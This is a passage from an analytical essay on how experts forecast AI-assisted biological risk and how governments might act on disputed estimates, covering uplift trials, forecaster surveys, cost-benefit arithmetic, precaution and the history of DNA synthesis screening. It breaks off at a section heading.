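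The evidence that the panel misjudged the novices is also stronger than the evidence that it misjudged LLMs. The panel forecast that 27 per cent of the people with LLMs would succeed, or about 21 of the 77, but only four did. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. But so few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial can't rule out a true uplift of 2.3.

The ranking of the three groups is less certain than it looks. If virologists really predicted no differently from everyone else, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one in the forecasts for the LLM group about 6.5 per cent of the time. For the gap between superforecasters and all the experts, the corresponding probability is about 24 per cent. Parry and colleagues also repeatedly redrew the panel at random from its own members, and the groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the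 draws. They call the order robust, which seems generous because it may have changed in nearly a quarter of the draws and all of this concerns a single trial.

### Fivefold skill, twofold risk

The same panel forecast the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, using a broader definition. The outbreak had to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

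That is a modest change for people who had expected about five times as many successes with LLMs as the trial recorded. But much of the risk they were forecasting has little to do with novices, since a laboratory accident or a state programme could cause an outbreak. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, while the forecasters were asked about 2028.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine that someone had repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of the risk was 0.3 per cent if only 5 per cent of the novices with LLMs succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent succeeded with LLMs and 5 per cent without (a fivefold uplift), and 1.3 per cent if half of the novices succeeded. Each group of forecasters expected more risk if novices did better, but the risk rose much more slowly than the success rate, roughly doubling when the success rate rose fivefold.

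One possible reason is that novices account for only part of the original risk. Suppose their share is s, their part of the risk grows in proportion to their success, and everything else stays the same. A fivefold gain in their success then multiplies the total risk by (1 − s) + 5s. For the risk to rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, s must be about one-third. With the same share, a tenfold gain would raise the risk to 1.2 per cent, close to the forecasters' 1.3 per cent. Nobody asked the forecasters whether they reasoned this way, and other explanations also fit. They may have thought, as Righetti does, that the newly capable people would be less likely to attempt an attack.

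The forecasters expected novices to improve slowly. Their median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6 to 7.5 per cent. This range measures agreement among the forecasters, not each one's confidence, but they agreed more closely than a small trial could justify. If the true success rate were 7 per cent, a group of 77 people could easily produce a result from 1 to 13 per cent. The forecasters seem to have stayed close to the one result they had seen. The models' advice on molecular cloning improved noticeably between mid-2025 and 2026, so a larger rise would not be surprising.

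### What the median hides

The panel's answers varied widely around 0.3 per cent. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, which is the difference between one such outbreak about every 20,000 years and one about every century.

The forecasters who best predicted the laboratory trial did not agree much more closely about the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 most accurate, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, who had foreseen that novices would struggle. Their median risk estimate was somewhat lower, at 0.18 per cent, but the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a roughly seventyfold difference.

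The whole panel's answers were much closer together in the second survey. By then the forecasters had seen both the trial's results and one another's predictions, so nobody can tell how much each narrowed the range. People sometimes move towards a group's view because its members have good reasons, or because they dislike being the exception. The narrower range would be better evidence of real agreement if the forecasters had seen only the results.

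A group's forecast also depends on how its members' answers are combined. Suppose five experts put a yearly risk at 0.005, 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent. The median is 0.3 per cent, but the mean is about 2.3 per cent. Someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it includes the possibility that the most worried expert is correct. But that expert's answer accounts for most of the mean, which falls to about 0.34 per cent without it. The median limits the influence of a careless or exaggerated answer, but it also ignores how high the highest estimates are.

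Combining different groups can hide a disagreement as well. In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which Bridget Williams and her colleagues discuss in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The median estimate among seven specialists in biological risk was a 1 per cent chance that disease would cause human extinction by 2100. Among 77 superforecasters it was 0.012 per cent, more than 80 times lower. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular dangers, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. Either at least one group had not connected its overall estimate to its estimates of particular dangers, or the specialists were thinking of dangers that the tournament's questions did not cover. The institute had also recruited some of the specialists through organisations concerned with existential risk, so the specialists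 were probably more worried than most people in their field.

### Surveys from before LLMs

Experts were estimating the chance of biological attacks long before chatbots existed. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 security specialists. Their mean estimate of the chance of a biological attack within ten years was 32.6 per cent, but the median was 20 per cent. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) documents how other people reported the survey. One blog post described a probability of 30 to 40 per cent as an *increase* in probability of 30 to 40 per cent. One news headline announced a 70 per cent chance of nuclear terrorism, although that figure covered nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological attacks together.

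Others doubted the experts themselves. The Wall Street Journal's Carl Bialik argued that arms specialists are naturally inclined to overstate risk, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. A team that used Lugar's figures to estimate the cost of nuclear terrorism warned that the specialists were not a random sample, but used the figures anyway because it preferred a little information to none.

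Three years later, a commission set up by Congress went further, predicting that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought they could get a biological weapon more easily than a nuclear one. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* says the commission's report arguably did not substantiate the prediction.

No mass-casualty biological attack took place in either period, which is weak evidence that the forecasts were exaggerated. Even if Lugar's experts had the probability exactly right, there was about a two-in-three chance of ten years without an attack. Their 32.6 per cent chance over ten years is equivalent to nearly 4 per cent a year, 13 times the institute's 0.3 per cent. But the two forecasts can't be compared directly, because an attack can be far smaller than an epidemic that kills 100,000 people,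 as the anthrax letters of 2001 were.

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) argued that anyone judging the security risks of biological research must first work out how likely biological weapons are to threaten a country. They surveyed 59 American experts in fields that included biology, public health, defence and counterterrorism. They used a version of the *Delphi* method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The method aims to let participants learn from one another without deferring to the most senior or persuasive.

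*Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie 2015), presented to a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, reported that after two rounds the experts still disagreed widely about the threat. They considered an attack by a state significantly less likely than one by terrorists or other non-state groups. Of the 59 experts, 51 thought there should be a "red line" for research that investigates biological threats, but few of them defined it, so they may not have agreed on what to do.

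Since none of these experts was thinking about LLMs, part of today's disagreement probably predates them. Two people whose estimates of the danger without AI differ a hundredfold will still disagree about the danger with AI, even if they agree exactly on how much AI helps.

### The 70 per cent figure

In the most widely reported recent survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether and when AI would meaningfully increase the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, not how probable an attack was. They surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, but only 25 answered the optional section on chemical and biological weapons. Of those who did, 33 per cent thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk, 37 per cent expected it to do so within two to three years, and 12 per cent thought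 it was unlikely ever to do so. The first two groups make up the 70 per cent that Bettelheim and Owens presented as a share of all the participants, but that figure represents about 17 people.

Those 25 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have run from about 50 to 85 per cent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited people through their professional networks, and some participants suggested others. The researchers acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

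A rise in the yearly risk from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent and a tenfold rise could both count as meaningful. In their written answers, participants repeated familiar disagreements. Most accepted that AI can design pathogens, but some insisted that growing, storing and spreading them was still the hard part. They also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes were the main danger. Opinion was less evenly divided on whether AI favours attackers or defenders, with 52 per cent choosing attackers and 12 per cent defenders.

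Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was surprised by how much the group agreed. She said she heard less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a wet lab (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). She also gave the 70 per cent as the share who thought AI was *already* increasing the risk, which is more than double the real figure. The virologists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel knew how hard laboratory work is, yet they overestimated the novices more than anyone else, so a lack of laboratory experience may not be why security officials worry.

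### Can anyone check these forecasts?

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if the events they call 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can check this every week, but nobody can check it for an epidemic that may happen once in several centuries. A decade without one would be likely whether the yearly risk was 0.3 or 1.5 per cent. It would take about 250 years without one for that record to be 20 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one.

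Better risk models do not remove the problem. Righetti cites pairs of experts who used similar models of nuclear terrorism or laboratory accidents and reached vastly different conclusions. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered having LLMs play the part of the experts, but some objected that nobody had validated the method. There is also no reliable human standard to compare the LLMs with, because groups of human experts disagree.

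Short-term questions, such as the result of a trial, only partly test forecasters. They can expose bad ones, but may not identify who is good at forecasting rare events. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were answered soon, and Williams and her colleagues say it is unclear whether skill on such questions extends to longer-range ones.

Expert forecasts have so far erred in both directions. LLMs matched the best virologists on a written test about five years or more before participants in the 2025 study expected them to. The panel for the follow-up expected LLMs to help novices in the laboratory more than they appeared to. Someone could cite only the first error to argue that experts underestimate the danger, or only the second to argue that they exaggerate it. Nobody knows which error matters more for estimating the risk.

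The recent estimates are also less independent than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both of the main studies, two of its staff co-wrote the report on national security practitioners, and it helped Righetti survey the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his model. The panel's median estimate of the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker was 0.1 per cent a year, rising to 0.6 per cent with more capable AI. These figures resemble the institute's, but the panel had already seen Righetti's estimates, and later participants in any of these surveys may have known the earlier results.

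The forecasts are more useful for comparing risks than for judging how large they are. When the same people estimate the risk with and without safeguards, those who habitually exaggerate will probably do so both times, so some of the exaggeration cancels out. The fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent is therefore better evidence of what experts think safeguards can do than either number is of the danger itself, but it is still a judgement about safeguards that nobody had tested against a real attack. The 0.3 per cent baseline is even weaker evidence, and a policy that makes sense if the risk is 0.3 per cent but not if it is 0.005 per cent needs another justification too.

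Williams and her colleagues suggest asking more questions whose answers will soon be known, such as what proportion of DNA synthesis companies will screen their orders voluntarily. The forecast that 7 per cent of novices with LLMs would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial can also be checked if someone runs the trial.

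## Must experts agree before governments act?

Better experiments will not settle every dispute about the risk, so experts will probably still disagree when governments next have to decide on safeguards. Governments that wait for agreement are in effect deciding to keep the present rules.

### The case for waiting

Safeguards cost money and can slow useful science. Most people who use AI for biology are trying to understand or treat disease. A rule that delays a vaccine can lead to deaths, although nobody will be able to identify which deaths the delay caused.

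An early rule can also target the wrong thing. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that researchers still disagree about whether it is a good guide to danger. A small biological design tool could fall below any such threshold.

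Requiring experts to agree first gives some protection against laws passed in alarm. If governments had passed sweeping laws because of the 2008 congressional commission's prediction about weapons of mass destruction, scientists might still be subject to them. Requiring agreement may also protect against *capture*, in which an industry or interest group shapes a rule to benefit itself. A large AI company can afford paperwork that would ruin a small competitor, so it may exaggerate a danger to get the paperwork required. That would be harder if it had to convince many kinds of experts.

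Arguments for waiting until there is more evidence have influenced legislation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes and criticises several of them. In 2024, members of Congress opposed a Californian bill on advanced AI models because they saw little scientific evidence that such models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood the marginal risks of AI.

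### How much evidence is enough?

Governments that wait for proof may get it only when the harm occurs. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. That record helped engineers disregard warnings. Similarly, the absence of any AI-assisted epidemic so far is weak evidence that the risk is low.

How much evidence to demand depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with checking that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Testing can't make either conclusion certain, so the inspectors have to decide when to stop. They should demand much more evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Rudner concluded that scientists make a value judgement whenever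 they accept or reject a hypothesis, even if they don't notice.

Some arithmetic makes the point more exact. Let A be the cost of imposing a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, B the cost of lacking one that turns out to be necessary, and q the probability that it is necessary. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × A, and not acting has an expected cost of q × B. Acting is therefore better when

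q > A / (A + B)

If lacking a necessary safeguard is as bad as having a needless one, the threshold for acting is a 50 per cent chance that the safeguard is needed. If lacking it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Someone who insists on 95 per cent certainty is in effect treating a needless safeguard as 19 times as bad as a missing one. That might be reasonable for a ban on a whole field of research, but it would be hard to defend for a reporting form.

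Scientists also make value judgements long before they state a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined a study of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists read the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The 1990 panel, which a contractor assembled at the paper industry's request, settled disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its regulation as a result of the panel's findings. Counting every doubtful case as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while counting none of them puts public health at greater risk.

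Uplift trials involve similar choices. Gupta and colleagues used a strict definition of material uplift in their study for Amazon, which made a false alarm less likely but a missed danger more likely. Amazon would bear much of the harm from a false alarm but very little of the harm from an epidemic, so a government might reasonably choose a different balance. A bigger trial can reduce both kinds of error, but it costs more.

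The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin argued that scientists should leave weighing the consequences of error to the people who use the science. On this view, Hong and colleagues were right to report an 85.5 per cent probability that LLMs help novices at least a little, and to let others decide what to do about it. Rudner had already objected that anyone who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His objection is not very convincing, because a scientist can report an estimate along with the doubts about it.

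Douglas's better reply is that an official who sees only the total number of tumours cannot reconsider how the pathologists classified the doubtful slides. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Publishing the raw results and explaining each threshold would let outsiders redo some of the judgements, though biosecurity researchers often have good reasons to keep details private.

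### What agreement can and cannot do

Governments have acted without proof before. *Using science to perfect the world a tough proposition* (2003) reports an example from the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. After Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, her 1962 book about pesticides, President Kennedy ordered a review of pesticide policy, which eventually led to the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. Oreskes (2004), in *Science and Public Policy*, argued that opponents of environmental measures are wrong to demand proof and scientists are wrong to promise it. In her view, scientists can at best offer a robust consensus that remains open to revision, and informed opinions about what may happen if a government acts or doesn't.

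Consensus does not guarantee action either. In *Beyond the Ivory Tower*, Oreskes found overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are changing the climate, yet governments have continued to argue about what to do.

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that a complicated problem has an "excess of objectivity", meaning so many sound facts that each side can build a respectable case from them. Scientists' training also affects which facts they consider important. In 2001 two ecologists reported that genes from engineered maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A geneticist who engineered crops dismissed the paper as worthless because of its methods. An ecologist who studied how genes spread between plants agreed that half of it was weak, but thought the other half was well supported. The dispute over uplift similarly divides people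 who study what models can explain from people who study why weapons programmes failed.

Sarewitz compares such disputes with the 2000 US presidential election, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. Officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted, and a later unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid. The courts settled the matter in 36 days. Most people accepted the result because they accepted the process, even though nobody had established the true total. Sarewitz concludes that societies must settle disagreements about values through politics before science can help.

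The comparison with a presidential election is limited because Americans could choose another president four years later, whereas an epidemic can't be reversed. Much of the dispute over uplift is also about forecasts and causes, and evidence can change people's views on those. Sarewitz's argument applies better to the question of who should bear the burden of proof than to whether novices can learn cell culture from a chatbot.

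If agreement is useful but not essential, governments need to know what kind to look for. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore warn against demanding unanimity, because panel members have a reason to hide their doubts when their advice counts only if everyone agrees. They would rather the group let a conclusion stand as its joint position and openly report that a minority disagrees. In their view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, which improves when others have to take the minority seriously.

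The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, does some of this. It reaches conclusions by discussion instead of voting, describes uncertainty in standard terms and can publish alternative interpretations. Bommasani would like NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to develop a similar process. He suggests that it cover, among other subjects, how to test AI models, and notes that experts do not currently agree on any biosecurity test.

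He also acknowledges the criticism of the climate panel that people seeking consensus tend to focus on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and may leave out extreme ones. This matters a great deal for biology, since a biosecurity panel that published only its median forecast would have the same fault.

### A break-even example

People who disagree about a risk can still agree on a measure if it is cheap enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and that a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of one. If that chance is p, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of

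p × 0.5 × $1 trillion

a year. A safeguard costing $100 million a year pays for itself if p is above 0.02 per cent ($100 million divided by $500 billion). One costing $2 billion a year pays only if p is above 0.4 per cent.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.05 per cent and someone who puts it at 1 per cent should both want the $100 million safeguard, even though one estimate is 20 times the other, but they will disagree about the $2 billion one. A third person, who puts the risk at 0.005 per cent, should reject both. Their expected loss is only $50 million a year, so even a safeguard that removed the risk completely would not be worth $100 million. They would support the cheaper safeguard only if it had other benefits, such as preventing laboratory accidents. None of these estimates is unusual, since the middle half of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel covered the same range.

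The calculation depends on the total risk, whether or not AI is responsible for it. If the risk without AI is already 0.05 per cent, the $100 million safeguard pays for itself even if AI adds nothing. The size of AI's uplift affects the decision only if it could raise the total risk past a break-even point. People who disagree about that uplift may therefore have no reason to disagree about a cheap safeguard.

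This calculation assumes that the safeguard works. For the person whose estimate is 0.05 per cent, the expected loss is $500 million a year, so the $100 million safeguard must remove at least a fifth of the risk to justify its cost. If they think it has a one-in-three chance of halving the risk and a two-in-three chance of doing nothing, the expected reduction is only about 17 per cent, and they should reject it. The person whose estimate is 1 per cent can be much more doubtful about the safeguard and still accept it, because it needs to remove only a hundredth of the risk.

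Safeguards also overlap. If the $100 million measure has already halved the risk, the $2 billion measure has less left to prevent, and its break-even point doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. The calculation leaves out delays to research, unless someone adds them to the cost, and the possibility that an attacker will switch to another method. It also treats a small chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. People who buy insurance pay more than their expected loss to avoid a large one, and a government might sensibly do the same to avoid a catastrophe. The calculation also leaves out fairness, since the companies and scientists who pay for a safeguard may get only a small part of the benefit.

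The same figures can show when waiting makes sense. Suppose an official thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.05 or 1 per cent, and expects to learn which from research within a year. On average, the $2 billion safeguard would bring a net benefit of $625 million during that year. If the safeguard is easy to repeal, the official should adopt it now and drop it if the risk turns out to be low. But if it also has a set-up cost, waiting gives the official an even chance of avoiding that cost, and is the better choice if the set-up cost is more than $1.25 billion. The case for waiting therefore depends on how hard a measure is to undo and whether the research will provide an answer.

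### Precaution

Several approaches let a government act without settling on one probability. The best known is the *precautionary principle*. Under the milder form, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, they should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. A stricter form forbids a risky activity until someone shows that it is safe.

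In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the stricter form of the precautionary principle because both acting and not acting carry risks. Banning biological design tools might prevent an engineered epidemic, but it might also delay the treatment for a natural one. A principle that forbids unproven risks would forbid both imposing the ban and not imposing it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems clear only because people overlook one of the dangers, often because the other is easier to imagine.

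He still supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. It gives special weight to the worst outcomes but also considers the downsides of avoiding them. Biological risk partly fits this description, since experts do estimate its probability but their estimates are very far apart. His objection also does not apply to the milder form of the principle, which holds that governments need not wait for scientific certainty before acting but does not show which measures are worth their downsides.

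### Choosing for many futures

Governments can also look for a measure that does reasonably well whichever expert is right. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed methods for this in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). An analyst tests each policy against a wide range of futures and looks for the conditions in which it fails, instead of predicting the most likely future and finding the best policy for it.

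One way to compare the results is by *regret*, which is how much less a policy achieves in a particular future than the best available policy would have. The table applies this to the two invented safeguards, assuming that each halves whatever risk remains, and gives the yearly net benefit in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Risk is 0.005% | Risk is 0.05% | Risk is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
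| Neither safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,400 |
| $100 million safeguard | −75 | 150 | 4,900 | 500 |
| $2 billion safeguard | −1,975 | −1,750 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Both safeguards | −2,063 | −1,725 | 5,400 | 2,063 |

The $100 million safeguard is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is not far from the best in the other two. Someone who wanted to limit the largest possible regret would choose it without needing to estimate how likely each future is.

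But the answer depends on which futures the analyst includes. If someone adds a future in which the yearly risk is 5 per cent, adopting both safeguards gives the smallest maximum regret. Even a very unlikely scenario can justify almost any expense if it is frightening enough, so experts who disagree about probabilities may argue instead about which futures to include.

Governments can also decide in advance how they will respond to new evidence. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 workshop at which about 25 experts discussed AI and biological risk. They strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a measurable sign of danger to a response chosen beforehand. Experts can accept the same rule even if one expects the sign to appear next year and another expects it never to appear, because the sceptic expects that the response will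 never be triggered.

The Virology Capabilities Test shows why if-then rules are attractive but hard to write. Experts had expected a much higher risk once an LLM matched top virologists, but after one did, a later panel gave the original, lower figure. An if-then rule would have prevented governments from quietly changing their standard after it was met. But if the estimate fell because the test turned out to be a poor guide to laboratory work, the rule would have committed governments to a response that was no longer justified. A rule that triggered a review by a fixed date would be safer than one that triggered a ban.

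### Agreement for different reasons

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Sunstein called this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Judges, for example, may reach the same verdict even if they would never agree on a theory of justice. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies the idea to AI policy, where some researchers worry mostly about present harms and others about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas, who wrote the paper, consider such agreements useful when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

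Stix and Maas draw on the history of other technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences kept to a few concrete policy goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. Their work helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. By contrast, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s reduced the debate to a caricature, which may have weakened their influence over policy. Stix and Maas chose these few cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases don't show how often co-operation succeeds.

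The same approach could work in biosecurity. People worried about AI, laboratory accidents or hostile states might all want better detection of outbreaks, and they wouldn't have to agree on how much AI helps someone cause biological harm. The screening of synthetic DNA orders has attracted support from people with different concerns.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle. Because the participants never examine their differences, nobody knows which new question will divide them. For example, if a measure worked against accidents but not against deliberate attacks, some supporters would want to expand it and others to abolish it. An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. People who call for an early agreement also assume that the problem is urgent, which is often part of the dispute.

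Vague agreements are the worst kind because they discourage further argument without producing a policy. Stix and Maas contrast a general promise to develop AI responsibly, which is vague, with a certification scheme that lists specific safety tests. Most experts in the survey by Boddie and colleagues wanted a "red line", but few defined one, so their agreement is close to the vague kind.

### Rules that produce evidence

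In 2025 the argument about waiting became a debate about "evidence-based AI policy". The previous year, Bommasani and 16 other researchers had called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. The two sides have much in common, and Bommasani and Casper had worked together on the sceptical paper by Peppin and colleagues.

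Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Companies also have a reason not to record dangers, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's worried email could be used against them in court. A government that relies on this evidence will neglect dangers that nobody had a reason to look for.

Casper and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing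 information.

They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, among them the European Union, China and the United States, fully required independent risk assessments. If companies had to report incidents, the public would no longer depend on their willingness to publish biology cases like Anthropic's five.

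Bommasani and his co-authors had also called for registration, model evaluations and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gave regulators no particular role. In his later paper, Bommasani describes "aggressively pursuing" evidence and consensus as better than making policy without scientists. The two groups still disagree mainly about whether such measures should be compulsory. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case, because companies that volunteer information can leave out whatever embarrasses them, and a government can require a report without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

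Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the drawbacks. They describe the main drawback of registration as some extra paperwork and call the risk practically negligible. That may be true for a large AI company, but an academic group that releases a biological design tool may have nobody to do the paperwork. A detailed public report on a model's dangerous abilities could also help people who want to cause harm. Casper and colleagues partly address this by suggesting redacted reports for the public and full ones for the authorities.

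They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those once made by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008) describe demands for scientific certainty as a surprisingly effective political tactic. This history shows that people can abuse such demands, but not that everyone who makes them does. Tobacco companies kept asking for more research after scientists had good evidence that smoking kills. There is much less evidence that AI helps people cause epidemics, so an honest person could ask for more.

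Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had company affiliations that it did not disclose. Readers should have known about them, but the affiliations don't make the argument wrong.

How much a government should pay for evidence depends on which decisions the evidence might change. The official who thought the risk equally likely to be 0.05 or 1 per cent would gain an average of $625 million a year by adopting the $2 billion safeguard without further research. Knowing the true risk would raise the average gain to $1.5 billion, because the official would then adopt the safeguard only if the risk was high. That knowledge is worth up to $875 million a year, far more than any uplift trial is likely to cost. A real trial would be worth less, since it would show only how much AI helps with part of the work. It would be worth nothing to an official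 who would make the same decision whatever the result.

### Could broad support be a mistake?

A measure may have wide support only because its supporters share an error. Most of the panel that predicted the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues overestimated how well the novices would do. Many American officials wrongly believed that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. The number of supporters is weak evidence for a measure if they all got their information from the same few sources.

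Support for a measure is better evidence in its favour when supporters have different reasons, because one mistake is less likely to undermine all of them. Suppose a measure has three independent justifications, each with a 40 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. But all three usually depend on the measure working. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it does, the chance that it is both justified and effective falls to 39 per cent. People who otherwise disagree can all assume that the measure works without noticing, since none of them has a reason to challenge it.

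Supporters of a policy may also have a common interest in it. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers because they removed legal competition. In biosecurity, a company that already runs a safety check may sincerely want it to be compulsory and also expect to gain when competitors have to pay for it. Researchers and campaigners may gain funding or influence from a new programme.

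A rule can be good even if its supporters have mixed motives, and compulsory checks can be the only way to stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. But mixed motives are a reason for a government to look at who would pay for the rule, and to ask those who were not consulted, such as small laboratories and new companies. Support is more persuasive when it comes from people who expect to lose by the rule. The supporters all assume that the safeguard works, and the government should test this by paying people to try to defeat it under controlled conditions and recording how often they succeed.

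## Why do people who disagree about AI support screening of DNA orders?

Dario Amodei has warned that AI could soon allow many more people to mount a biological attack. Sayash Kapoor co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and the sceptical paper by Peppin and colleagues. In June 2026 both signed an open letter asking American legislators to make synthesis screening compulsory. The signatories argue that people can support screening whatever they think about AI. Their argument largely holds for screening itself, but less well for their demand that Congress act quickly.

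### How a company screens an order

NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a paper from a US commission on biotechnology, describes how companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders. The company, or a specialist firm acting for it, checks the sequence and then the customer. If neither check finds a problem, the company makes and ships the DNA. Otherwise it refuses the order and may alert the authorities.

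Software checks the sequence against databases of genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Specialists call material that needs a closer look a *sequence of concern*. Legitimate orders can match, because vaccine developers need such material and harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Under the main industry protocol, a human expert reviews each match and accepts the order, rejects it, or asks for further checks on the customer.

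The company confirms the customer's identity and, for a sequence of concern, checks that they have a legitimate use for it. It also keeps a record of the order so that investigators can later find out who bought what.

### An idea older than chatbots

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about DNA orders to 2002, when scientists made a working virus from synthetic DNA without a natural sample. One of them described the work as a warning about terrorism. Two years later, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed checking every order. In 2006, a Guardian journalist invented a company and ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be as harmless as possible, for delivery to a house in London.

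That December, a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards. It also wanted federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from companies that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need a new regulator.

Companies were already screening orders but disagreed about how thorough to be. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated check against a list of dangerous sequences. It was faster and cheaper than having experts review matches, but critics thought it less effective, and the two companies dropped it within months. That November they joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to use expert reviewers, check customers and keep records for eight years.

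The US health department issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and a review five years later found widespread compliance. Some scholars doubted that cheap synthetic DNA had added much to the danger, because biological work still required tacit knowledge. Experts on DNA synthesis were already divided over how much skill matters, as experts on AI are now.

The case for screening therefore predates LLMs, as the signatories say. There is less historical support for compulsory screening, which the US government declined to adopt for most of this period, though some experts had come to favour it before ChatGPT appeared. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, for example, welcomed the 2010 guidance and argued against stricter oversight, but in 2021 she testified in favour of a Maryland bill that would have required DNA suppliers to obtain certification.

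### The argument of the letter

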